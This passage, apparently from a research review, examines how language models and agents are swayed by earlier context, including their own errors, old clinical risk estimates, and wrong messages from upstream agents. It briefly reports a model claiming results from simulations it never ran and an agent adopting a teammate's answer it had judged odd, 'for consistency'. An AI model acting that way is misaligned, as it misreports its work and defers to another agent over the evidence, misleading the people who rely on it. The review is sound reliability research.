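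This matters in practice because newer Claude models keep their earlier reasoning by default. If removing that reasoning is what protects a model, they may have less protection than the Qwen3 results suggest. But removing it can also hurt performance. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a fixed-length code, through 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones. On one provider's servers, 34 runs with the reasoning kept in context produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct. (Another 71 runs never produced a code, though some of these were aborted development runs.) When they removed the reasoning, the success rate fell sharply. The running sum is unusual because the visible conversation holds everything the model needs.

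The reasoning models' written thoughts did not refer back to their earlier answers, so the models were probably re-deriving the total by adding up the numbers for all the words again. Many reasoning models can do this. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues sent all the words in a single turn, and GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. But a model that re-derived the total in the five-turn example would answer −14, which is a mistake under the definition of turn accuracy. The scores probably stayed stable either because the scoring also accepted the true total or because the models did use their previous total after all. Sinha and colleagues do not discuss this.

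### What helped in the running sum

For models without reasoning mode, the most effective simple remedy was to show them less of their history. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in context, and the fewer they kept, the longer Gemma3 12B stayed accurate. In their task, the model needs only the dictionary, the latest total and the new word, so dropping older turns removes errors without removing anything it needs. An agent that recommends medical treatment can't safely drop older turns, because the patient may have mentioned a severe reaction to penicillin twenty turns ago.

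Asking the models to check themselves did not solve the problem. In each turn, the researchers told them to re-examine their last total and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum before handling the new word. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks used up their context, and accuracy then fell more steeply. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode gained almost nothing and often made mistakes in the check itself. This fits models' wider difficulty in noticing their own mistakes. Taking a majority vote among several answers at each turn also helped only slightly.

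A running total exists only in the text, so correcting the text solves the problem. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from planted histories of this kind, but that an agent's mistake may already have changed a file or record, which editing the history will not repair.

### Leaving earlier replies out of real conversations

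Ordinary conversations are less structured than a running sum, and a model's earlier replies are often useful in them. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds. Four models answered the later messages with different amounts of history, and GPT-5 judged whether each answer was better or worse than one written with the full history. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well or better with a shorter history.

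| History the model sees | Staying on topic | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 4 | 3 |
| Only the last exchange | 4 | 3 |
| User's messages, without any replies | 2 | 1 |
| Only the current message | 0 | 0 |

The standard was fairly generous, allowing a gap of up to ten percentage points between the confidence intervals. Removing every reply still lowered quality for most models, but shortening the replies to a sentence mostly did not.

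Whether a model's earlier replies helped depended on what the user asked next. Huang and colleagues examined two models, Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2. About 36% of later messages were new requests that made sense by themselves, and the models handled these about as well without their earlier replies. They did worse on follow-up questions when those replies were missing. In one conversation, a user who had asked for references then wrote that "the second one" was not working, and a model can't tell which reference that is without seeing its list. Some follow-ups were still answerable because the user gave enough detail for the model to start from scratch.

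Earlier replies caused errors when the model reused something from them that no longer applied. One user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later wanted to use another method, t-SNE, instead. The model copied a UMAP setting from the earlier code into the new program, which caused a bug, but it wrote correct code when the earlier code was removed from its context. Removing earlier replies also recovered some of the accuracy that models lose when a user reveals the details of a maths problem over several turns. Models tend to guess missing details early and keep those guesses after the user provides the real information.

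Huang and colleagues estimate that this kind of carry-over affected 14% of GPT-5.2's turns. When they replaced the replies before 96 of the affected turns with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in every case. This shows that the length of the earlier replies didn't cause the problem, but it is a weak test of anything more, because a model can't carry over a bug from code that is no longer in its context.

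The main comparison does not isolate the effect of errors either, because it removes good and bad replies together, and most of the replies came from other models in the original logs. In an additional test where the models saw their own replies, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did better without them, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still gave better answers with them. Stronger models may write replies that are more worth keeping, although Qwen3-4B is the smallest of the four.

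One compromise is to decide at each turn whether to include the model's earlier replies. Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict when GPT-5.2 needed them. With the classifier, GPT-5.2 kept over 99% of its full-history performance and used 87% as many tokens. The classifier was not very good at identifying which turns needed the history, so performance held up mostly because including it often makes little difference.

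### An inherited value without new errors

One accuracy score can hide several different problems. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a study from October, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per turn, with reasoning mode off and the model's own answers kept in the history. For each record the model had to do three things, which Serval scored separately:

- Say how many records it had seen so far.
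- Copy out the record's code and add its two numbers.
- Report a duplicate instead if the same code had appeared before.

The counter was right in all 8,000 steps across 20 runs, and a repeat on a second machine gave the same result. Errors in copying and adding showed no clear rise. Errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% of steps in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second. Self-conditioning may explain part of this rise but evidently not all of it, because the rate also rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the history. That comparison rests on few errors, 3 in 2,682 steps before the halfway point and 5 in 385 after it. Duplicates of much earlier entries, which the model missed more often, appear only late in the ledger, and by then there are also more old codes to confuse with new ones.

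Serval then planted an error in the counter by raising the model's count by ten at about step 100. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number and was still exactly ten too high about 20 steps later. These updates were correct by the running-sum measure, since each one added 1 to the previous count, so the false value had not made the model any less reliable at the task. Adding 1 is much easier than looking up a number and adding it to a total, which may be why the planted error did not cause new ones.

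When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs, even with no planted error. In a shorter version of this test, it failed in 15 of 20 runs. Stating the correct count before every message prevented all of these failures, while neutral text of the same length did not help. Stating the correct count only once, after the first error, corrected the counter for at least five steps in just 8 of 15 runs, and 4 of those 8 later went wrong again.

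These results suggest that developers should restate important values often instead of leaving the agent to take them from its own earlier answers. But somebody has to know the right value. Serval supplied it in the experiment, and a system that restated a wrong count before every message would presumably make things worse.

### Signs of the effect in agents' work

Outside such controlled tasks, it is hard to show that one error caused the next. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. In one failed run, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. They acknowledge that people can often disagree about whether a step in these tasks is correct.

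An agent's errors also cluster. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The success rate would drop if seeing its own errors made the agent more likely to err again, but it would also drop if some edits were harder than others.

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) partly addresses this problem by comparing runs in which the same model attempted the same task. It covers 22 models and 108 tasks, with three attempts at each. Lee treats a tool as off the usual path if no more than half of the successful runs used it. After one call to such a tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too. Successful and failed runs looked alike in this respect for the first half of the task and clearly differed only towards the end, which suggests gradual drift rather than a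 single bad decision.

However, choosing an unusual tool is not necessarily a mistake, and some tools take several calls in a row to use. The result therefore shows that detours continue, but not that errors cause new errors. Lee estimates that if the third of runs that had strayed furthest were restarted three-quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise by 8.8 points. A restart also discards whatever those runs had got right, so the estimate is some evidence that keeping a bad history can do more harm than good.

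### Newer reasoning models and wrong drafts

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on harder material to see whether reasoning mode has solved the problem, as the Qwen3 results might suggest. They gave each model a problem with a wrong solution and told it to verify the solution before writing its own. The figures below are simple averages over problems from four mathematics competitions.

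| Model | Correct without a draft | Correct after one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

The two proprietary models lost little, but Qwen3-32B lost 16 points, even though Qwen3 models in reasoning mode had ignored a whole history of wrong totals. The tests differ in several ways. Cheng and colleagues put the draft in the prompt and told the model to examine it, and the drafts came from a set of strong open models instead of the model's own earlier turns. A competition problem is also much harder to solve from scratch than a sum, so a model is more likely to follow a ready-made approach.

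A number puzzle gave some evidence that models do pick up the approach of a wrong draft. Players must combine four numbers to make 24, and software can compare the structure of their solutions. After seeing a wrong draft, models wrote solutions closer to it in structure than the ones they wrote without it. So the reasoning models in the running-sum task may have done well because they never looked at their earlier answers, not because they could look at a wrong answer without being influenced.

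GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy also declined gradually when Cheng and colleagues had it repeatedly revise its own previous solution. Generating separate solutions and taking the most common answer raised its accuracy.

They also trained this model to reuse a draft that it judged correct and to start again when it found an error. After a wrong draft, its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on one competition and by 2 to 7 points on the other three. But the trained model also made less use of correct drafts, which accounts for part of this improvement. This happened even though the training examples contained equal numbers of correct and wrong drafts.

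## Do models revise an old judgment when the evidence changes?

In the running-sum and mathematics tests, the facts stayed the same, so a wrong answer had been wrong from the start. A patient's condition, however, changes over time. Suppose an agent in an intensive care unit estimates at 6 a.m. that a patient has a 20% chance of needing a ventilator within a day. By noon she is breathing faster and needs more oxygen. Even if 20% was a good estimate at 6 a.m., the agent now has to decide how far to move from it. It could change the estimate too little or overreact to the new readings.

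### Estimating risk with and without the last estimate

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested this on the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. Half went on a ventilator between 12 and 72 hours after admission. The researchers paired each with a patient of the same sex, similar age and same type of unit who did not. They took 6,580 snapshots of the records at 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission, all before any ventilation. At each snapshot, a model estimated the chance that the patient would go on a ventilator in the next 24 hours.

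The model did this under two conditions. In one, it saw only the patient's data. In the other, it also saw its assessment from the previous snapshot, including the risk estimate and the evidence for and against, and had to say whether it was keeping or revising that assessment.

The main model was Qwen3-8B. In the 4,580 snapshots that had an earlier assessment, showing it to the model moved the estimate further from the actual outcome in 46% of cases, moved it closer in 30%, and left it unchanged in the rest. Average error rose by 3.6 percentage points, counting the outcome as 100% if the patient went on a ventilator in time and 0% if not. The results were almost the same (47% worse, 29% better) in a second set of 2,000 patients, for whom the model predicted the use of drugs that raise blood pressure.

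Average error on the ventilator task rose by 0.4 to 3.6 points in all eight models that Zeng and Zhang tested. The follow-up experiments used only Qwen3-8B, which had the largest rise, so they may show the problem at its worst. Larger models were less affected in the Qwen and Mistral families but slightly more affected in MedGemma, a medical family.

These figures don't yet show that the model stuck to its old estimates, because seeing the old assessment might simply have raised its estimates for patients in general. Its estimates were on average 9.5 points higher with the old assessment in view, and a higher estimate means more error for every patient who does not go on a ventilator within 24 hours. At least half of the snapshots had that outcome. If about 69% did, an upward shift unrelated to the individual patient would account for the whole rise in error.

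### How hard does an old number pull?

To isolate the effect of the earlier estimate, Zeng and Zhang changed only that estimate and kept the patient's data fixed. They told the model that its previous figure had been 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and left the rest of the old assessment blank. Raising the earlier figure from 10% to 90% increased the new estimate by an average of 26.2 points, and by 24.5 points for the blood-pressure drugs.

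One way to read this is to treat the new estimate as a weighted average:

new estimate = w × old figure + (1 − w) × the model's own reading of the data.

The old figure changed by 80 points and the new estimate by 26.2, so w is 26.2/80, or about 0.3. If the data alone would lead the model to say 40%, an old figure of 10% lowers that to 31%, and one of 90% raises it to 55%. This is only an average, and in about 30% of snapshots the new estimate did not rise steadily with the old figure.

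The old figure deserved no weight, because the researchers had chosen it without regard to the patient. The model had no way to detect this, since the prompt presented the figure as the model's own earlier assessment. But even a real earlier estimate would have deserved little weight. Each snapshot summarised the previous 24 hours of data, which at these times covered the patient's whole stay in intensive care. The model therefore already had a summary of the readings behind any earlier estimate, so giving that estimate much weight would count those readings twice.

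The pull toward the supplied figure helped when that figure happened to favor the correct outcome. Average error was 33 points when the model was given 90% for a patient who went on a ventilator within 24 hours or 10% for one who did not, and 59 points when the figures were reversed.

### Stronger reactions to bad news

The same model responded readily to new evidence. Zeng and Zhang kept its old assessment fixed and invented new readings for breathing rate, blood oxygen saturation and oxygen supply. In a "strong" change, breathing rate changed by 14 breaths a minute, saturation by 7 percentage points and oxygen supply by 4 litres a minute.

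| Size of the change | Average effect of worse readings | Average effect of better readings |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 points | −11.7 points |
| Moderate | +30.9 points | −18.7 points |
| Strong | +45.2 points | −25.6 points |

Repeating the old readings moved the estimate by only 0.7 points on average, so the model was responding to the content of the evidence and not just to extra text.

Worse readings changed the model's risk estimate more than better ones did, but an estimate of 30% can rise by 70 points and fall by only 30. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction. By this measure, the model reacted slightly more to subtle improvements than to subtle deteriorations, but still reacted more to deterioration when the changes were moderate or strong. An agent that behaved this way would be slow to lower its risk estimate for a patient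 who was recovering.

Some of the difference may come from the test itself. The researchers kept all readings within physiological limits, so patients could not always improve as much as they could worsen. A patient with 97% oxygen saturation can lose seven points but can gain only three, and a patient without extra oxygen can't need less of it. These limits would matter most for the strong changes, where the difference was largest. A fall in saturation from 97% to 90% is also more alarming than a rise to 100% is reassuring, so a good doctor would react unevenly too.

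### Two prompts and a checking rule

Zeng and Zhang tried two changes to the prompt. In the first, they told the model to judge the current data and form its own estimate before looking at the old assessment. In the second, they warned it that the old assessment might be wrong, outdated or overconfident. The first change reduced the pull towards the old estimate by 1.4 points and the second by 1.3, but neither reduced the average error. With the warning, the average error rose by 0.4 points, and the share of snapshots that the old assessment made worse rose by four percentage points.

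The model could hardly follow the evidence-first prompt, because the old assessment was already in its context and, with reasoning mode off, it had no space to work out an independent estimate before answering. The warning was the same in every case, like the clinician's statement of doubt in the study by Lopez and colleagues, so it could not help the model tell good estimates from bad ones.

The third remedy was a rule that software applies after the model has answered. The model makes two estimates for each snapshot, one with the old assessment in view and one without. The software then scores seven measurements, such as oxygen saturation and blood acidity, as +1 if they have clearly worsened since the last snapshot, −1 if they have clearly improved, and 0 otherwise. It uses the estimate made with the old assessment only if the total is at least two in either direction and the old assessment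 moved the estimate in the same direction. Otherwise, it uses the estimate made without the old assessment.

Suppose the woman's oxygen saturation drops from 94% to 91% and her oxygen supply goes up by two litres a minute, while her other measurements stay steady. The total is +2. If the model estimates a 40% risk without its old assessment and 55% with it, the software uses 55%, because both the estimate and the measurements moved towards higher risk. If the old assessment had lowered the estimate to 30%, the software would use 40%.

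The rule kept 258 of the context-based estimates, or 5.6% of all predictions after the first snapshot. Of those 258, 46.9% were less accurate than the estimate made without the old assessment, compared with 60.4% of all the changed estimates. Random selections of the same size averaged about 60%, so the rule selected better revisions than chance would. A stricter version that required a total of three kept only 1.7%.

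Even so, the average error under the main rule was 0.05 points higher than it would have been without the old assessments. A hospital using this model would do about as well by leaving them out, and would need only one run instead of two.

### Would better models do the same?

Qwen3-8B could barely do the task. Zeng and Zhang report an AUROC of 0.545 without its old assessments and 0.541 with them. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with the outcome than to one without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model's average squared error was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time. Matching the patients made the task harder, but there is little reason for a model this weak to favor its own reading of the data over any number in its context. A more accurate model might give the old figure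 less weight.

The eight models were also small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the main one ran without reasoning mode. Reasoning can make a large difference to how well models update. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented protein families and told models each family's initial probability and how likely each test result was for each family. The models then had to update their probabilities as results came in. Without reasoning mode, all five models ended up giving the correct family a probability more than 30 points below what Bayes' rule gives. With reasoning mode on, the three models that had one came close to the correct probabilities.

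That test supplied every number needed for Bayes' rule, unlike a medical chart. When the calculation required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had never run, and it became accurate only once it could run code. So good models can do the arithmetic of updating, but they still have to be told, or judge for themselves, how much weight to give an old estimate.

Some newer models make the opposite mistake. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four models which of two patients should have priority for treatment. They then added one sentence about the patients' circumstances, such as that one was a primary caregiver, and asked again. The models gave their second answer either with or without seeing their first. Seeing the first answer made a clear difference in 16 of 32 comparisons. It made the model shift more towards the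 patient described in the new sentence in 11 of these, and less in five. Four of those five came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, the only model that tended to stick to its earlier answer.

Gibson and colleagues suggest that repeating a question with one new fact implies that the fact should matter. The models had instructions to focus on clinical factors, so a larger shift was usually an overreaction. When the researchers repeated the scenario with no new information, the answers did not drift significantly.

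*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) provides similar evidence from reasoning models that search for better biochemical designs. It uses the principle that a rational agent's next change of mind should not be predictable from its current belief, because the agent should already have made any predictable change. The models seemed to overwrite most of their prior belief at the first step, and by this test they were not entrenched. A general instruction to distrust old conclusions would be a poor remedy for models like these.

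### When the right diagnosis becomes too vague

A correct diagnosis can also fall short once later tests allow a more precise one. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 invented blood-cancer cases in three rounds, from a first clinic visit to long-term treatment planning. In each round, the model requested information one item at a time and then committed to a diagnosis.

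The first diagnosis was right in 307 of the 630 runs with complete results. By the third round, 156 of those 307 diagnoses (51%) were no longer right. The other 323 first diagnoses were wrong or only partly right, and the models had fixed 111 of them (34%) by the third round. The table includes some of the best and worst performers.

| Model | Fixed a diagnosis that was not fully right | Lost a right diagnosis |
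|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 4 of 8 | 2 of 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 9 | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 1 of 14 | 5 of 6 |
| All 32 models | 111 of 323 | 156 of 307 |

In Braitsch and colleagues' data, 65.6% of the diagnoses that were not fully right stayed that way, while 49.2% of the right ones stayed right, a ratio of 1.3. This doesn't support their claim that incorrect diagnoses persisted at "nearly twice the rate" of correct ones. The claim may come from comparing the 212 incorrect diagnoses that persisted with the 111 that the models fixed, a ratio of 1.9.

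"Lost" is also too strong a word for most of these runs. In one case, the expected answer in the first round was myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disease that can turn into leukaemia. By the third round, the expected answer was relapsed or treatment-resistant acute myeloid leukaemia, with a specific subtype, chromosome pattern and risk group. Of the 29 models that were right at first, 26 did not get full marks at the end. In the examples that Braitsch and colleagues print, the models had correctly moved to acute myeloid leukaemia but missed some of the details. In another case, where the core diagnosis was clear from the start, all 30 models that were right at first stayed right. Across all the cases, the number of completely wrong diagnoses fell from 107 in the first round to 73 in the third.

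Many of the missing details were in test results that the models never requested. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when the genetic results became available. A model that has already settled on "acute leukaemia" may be less likely to request further tests. But the study didn't test models that started the third round without their earlier diagnoses, so it can't show how much those diagnoses contributed to the drop.

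### Later evidence that makes the answer worse

A patient's opening complaint can act like an early diagnosis, because it suggests an answer before most of the evidence is in. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, asked six models to rate how urgently patients needed care, based on conversations with a triage nurse. The models did this after the first four turns, which contain the complaint, and again at four later points. They were not shown their earlier ratings.

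The study scores how closely urgency ratings agree with the correct level. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement, 1 means perfect agreement, and large errors lower the score more than small ones. Given a complete written record, the models scored 0.59 to 0.70. On 425 simulated conversations, they scored 0.32 to 0.47 after four turns and 0.33 to 0.46 after the whole conversation, so the later turns brought no general improvement. Three emergency clinicians, who could choose when to commit to a rating, scored 0.89 to 0.94 on 50 of these conversations. The best model scored 0.30 with the same choice. The clinicians tended to wait for later turns, while most models committed by the halfway point.

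Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the complaint, but their tests give this mixed support. When they deleted the first four turns, the final score fell by 0.04 to 0.09 for three models. For the other three, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 0.02 or less, which could be chance. The complaint may still have mattered to those models, since they could often work it out from the rest of the conversation. But moving the complaint to the end made no clear difference to any model's final score, so coming first gave it no special influence.

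The four open models changed their judgment as evidence came in, but they moved away from the right answer. The researchers could see the probability these models gave each rating, and the probability of the correct one typically fell by a factor of between two and six over the conversation. After the full simulated conversation, all six models scored lower with reasoning mode on than with it off.

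## What goes wrong when one agent hands a conclusion to another?

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often follow a bad message from another agent even when they have the evidence in front of them. Developers who chain agents together often expect a receiver with the evidence to benefit from good messages and ignore bad ones. In the emergency department example, the triage agent tells the treatment agent that the patient has pneumonia. If the treatment agent also gets the full chart, including the raised BNP, these developers would expect it to work out the diagnosis itself and treat the message as a second opinion.

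### The same evidence, with and without a message

In the study, an upstream agent read a question, wrote out some reasoning and gave an answer. A receiving agent got the same question and enough evidence to answer it, plus either the upstream agent's message or a placeholder such as "N/A". The 750 questions came from five benchmarks. BIRD involves writing database queries, DROP tests reading comprehension, and HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA require combining facts from several passages. Five models served as receivers. In the main tests the upstream agent was GPT-4o-mini, an older, small model. It got 13% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 61% of the BIRD questions wrong, without the researchers planting any errors.

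Five receivers were each tested on 750 questions, giving 3,750 receiver-question pairs. In 2,667 of these pairs, the receiver could solve the question alone, answering correctly in at least two of three runs without the message. With the message, the receiver answered incorrectly in 297 of those pairs (11%). The rate was highest for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD, at 32% (24 of 75 queries), even though the BIRD prompt said that the draft might be wrong and asked the receiver to correct it if necessary.

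Most of these errors were copied from the upstream agent. In 77 of the 82 overrides that Gong and colleagues examined, the receiver gave the upstream agent's specific wrong answer. If the message had merely confused the receivers, their mistakes would have varied more.

The 11% figure is too low to show how persuasive a wrong message is, because the upstream agent was right on many of the 2,667 questions. A better measure uses only questions that the receiver solved alone and the upstream agent got wrong. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini got 27% of these questions wrong after receiving the upstream agent's message, compared with 16% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 4% for Kimi K2.6.

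### Newer receivers had more to lose

Messages also helped receivers answer questions they would have failed alone. The table totals the paper's counts for the four benchmarks other than DROP, with 630 questions per receiver.

| Receiver | Right alone, wrong with the message | Wrong alone, right with the message | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 361 (12%) | 74 of 269 (28%) | +31 |
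| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50 of 388 (13%) | 72 of 242 (30%) | +22 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76 of 455 (17%) | 27 of 175 (15%) | −49 |
| GLM-5 | 54 of 483 (11%) | 12 of 147 (8%) | −42 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 51 of 497 (10%) | 17 of 133 (13%) | −34 |

The three strongest receivers did worse with messages from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, than without them. They solved more questions alone, so they had more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. They also gave up correct answers about as often as the weaker receivers did. A receiver that weighed the messages properly would have noticed how often they were wrong and mostly ignored them.

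A stronger upstream agent writes more useful messages. When GPT-5.4 wrote them instead of GPT-4o-mini, their effect on GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from −5.7 to +2.3 points on HotpotQA and from +7.7 to +29.3 points on MuSiQue. Stronger models wrote fewer wrong messages, but those messages still overrode correct answers.

Some features of the study may raise or lower these rates. The receivers always had the right passages or the full database description, which real agents often lack. The messages helped far more when receivers didn't have that evidence. On HotpotQA, the prompt asked for only a short final answer, so receivers had no room to work through a disagreement.

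### What the controls rule out

To test whether the receivers were deferring to a colleague, Gong et al. gave them the same wrong messages from HotpotQA under different labels. The table shows how often receivers missed questions they got right alone.

| How the prompt presented the message | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| From a teammate | 26.6% | 15.6% | 4.3% |
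| From an unverified tool | 25.0% | 12.5% | 4.3% |
| No source named | 28.1% | 15.6% | 8.6% |
| From a teammate, but the evidence takes precedence | 25.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |

None of the differences between the labels was statistically significant, so the word "teammate" does not explain the overrides. But each percentage comes from only 64 or 70 questions, and nobody tested a label with real authority, such as "senior physician". The instruction to put the evidence first also made no clear difference. Lopez and colleagues had more success with a statement of doubt about a clinician's list, perhaps because their models could list several diagnoses and keep their own alongside the clinician's, while Gong's receivers had to choose one answer.

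In a separate HotpotQA test, the content of the message caused the harm, rather than the second look itself. The receiver reviewed its answer in both conditions but saw the message in only one. Of the questions that the upstream agent got wrong, GPT-4o-mini answered 34 correctly only without the message and 5 correctly only with it.

Gong and colleagues also had receivers answer before seeing the message, to test whether it influenced them only because it came first. Receivers still benefited from correct messages, but still gave up correct answers for wrong ones. Committing to an answer first did not protect it in the medical tests by Manczak and by Ping either.

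On HotpotQA, step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference to how often the upstream agent's natural mistakes overrode a correct answer. It did help against planted mistakes, reducing DeepSeek's override rate from 45% to 9% and Kimi's from 15% to 1%. Tests with planted mistakes may therefore make reasoning look like a better defence than it is. One model has already found a natural mistake convincing, so another may well do the same.

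Receivers had usually found the right evidence, judging by their written reasoning. Two annotators read 60 overrides by DeepSeek and Kimi and judged that nearly all of them cited relevant passages. In one, the question was whether Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter is from the United States. DeepSeek wrote that Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut, noted that the teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", and gave the teammate's answer "for consistency". In another, the question was when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa. Working alone, DeepSeek had found a league win in 2005 and a cup win in 2010 and chosen the later one. After reading a message that gave 2005 as the answer, it quoted only the league win.

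### The verdict or the reasoning?

A message contains an answer and an argument for it. To test how closely receivers followed the answer and argument together, Gong and colleagues had another model rewrite each message to reach the opposite conclusion, making correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct.

| Questions | No message | Original message | Reversed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, upstream agent wrong | 57.4% | 37.0% | 66.7% |
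| HotpotQA, upstream agent right | 90.8% | 96.0% | 57.0% |
| MuSiQue, upstream agent wrong | 11.0% | 8.0% | 50.2% |
| MuSiQue, upstream agent right | 68.2% | 90.3% | 50.9% |

Accuracy on the easier HotpotQA questions fell from 96% when the message supported the correct answer to 57% when it supported a wrong one, even though the receiving agent had the same evidence in every condition.

The rewriting changed the argument as well as the answer. In a stricter version, the researchers changed only the final answer and at most one sentence, so most of the message still supported the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini switched to a wrong answer on 12 of 48 MuSiQue questions and 9 of 81 HotpotQA questions, while Kimi K2.6 did so on 3 of 49 and 2 of 83. On database queries, three receivers together made one such error in 113 attempts. A wrong final answer alone therefore has some influence on weaker receivers,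 but misleading a strong one seems to require a plausible argument.

*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) also found that most of the influence came from the reasons agents gave. Each agent in its chains passes on a numerical stance and a written reason. Later stances drifted by 0.097 when agents passed on both, 0.067 with only the reason, and 0.021 with only the number. Because a written reason could also state a verdict, the comparison does not completely separate the effect of verdicts from that of arguments.

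Receivers in these chains kept some independence. In the 366 handoffs where the stance they received differed from the one they would have reached from the evidence alone, they moved an average of 24% of the way back towards their own judgment. In a weighted average of the two stances, the received one would have a weight of about 0.76, compared with 0.3 for the old risk estimate in the intensive-care study. Receivers repeated the stance they received 76% of the time when the same model had written it and 53% of the time when a different model had.

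An upstream agent's reasoning can help the receiver even when its conclusion is wrong. Gong and colleagues looked at 87 MuSiQue questions that Kimi K2.6 got wrong as the upstream agent. Kimi's messages raised accuracy by 19 points on the 69 questions the receiver could not solve alone, but lowered it by 23 points on the 18 it could. In most of the cases where the messages helped, the correct answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning, and the receiver picked it out.

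### When does removing a message pay?

If wrong messages cause overrides, a system could remove them before the receiver reads them. Gong and colleagues first did this for messages they knew to be wrong. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on those questions rose by 10.9 points on BIRD and 1.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The gains were modest because the receiver was the same model as the upstream agent, so it usually could not solve these questions either. Removing correct messages lowered accuracy by 20.7 points on BIRD and 25.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

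A real system does not know which messages are wrong and has to rely on an error detector. What matters is the detector's precision, the share of the messages it flags that really are wrong. Removing flagged messages raises accuracy if

precision × gain > (1 − precision) × loss,

where the gain comes from removing a wrong message and the loss from removing a correct one. The break-even precision is therefore the loss divided by the sum of the two. On BIRD this is 20.7/31.6, or about 66%, and on 2WikiMultihopQA it is 25.4/27.1, or about 94%.

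Gong and colleagues tried Gemini 2.5 Pro as the detector.

| | BIRD | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream answers that were wrong | 61% | 13% |
| Wrong messages flagged | 61% | 44% |
| Correct messages flagged | 9% | 13% |
| Precision | 92% | 35% |
| Break-even precision | 66% | 94% |
| Accuracy with every message | 40.0% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy without flagged messages | 46.0% | 73.0% |

The changes in accuracy are small compared with the margin of error, but both are in the direction the break-even calculation predicts. The detector wrongly flagged a similar share of correct messages on both benchmarks. Its precision was much lower on 2WikiMultihopQA mainly because there were few wrong messages to find. To break even there while catching the same number of errors, it would have had to flag fewer than one in 200 correct messages. So filtering is most promising when the upstream agent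 is unreliable. If the triage agent is right nine times out of ten, an ordinary detector will probably do more harm than good.

Hiding the upstream agent's message helped more when the receiver was also a different model. On the BIRD questions that GPT-4o-mini had got wrong as the upstream agent, hiding its message from a GPT-4o-mini receiver raised accuracy by 10.9 points. When the researchers also replaced the receiver with GPT-4.1-mini, a model of about the same general accuracy, the gain was 17.4 points. A likely reason is that GPT-4o-mini tends to repeat its own mistakes, while another model makes different ones.

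Telling the receiving agent exactly where the upstream answer conflicted with the evidence gave the largest improvement. A general warning gave a smaller one, and pointing to the wrong place gave none. But a system can give the exact warning only if it has already found the error, which is most of the effort of correcting it.

### From a figure to a confident sentence

Over several handoffs, a wrong value can also change form, which may make it harder to recognise. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. An analyst agent uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase over the year. A writer agent turns this into a sentence about "significant cost headwinds" and supply chain disruptions. A reviewer agent, which has no access to the company's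 filings, finds the report consistent and approves it. To check the writer's sentence against the source, a reader has to trace it back to the 8.3% increase and then to the $71.2 billion figure.

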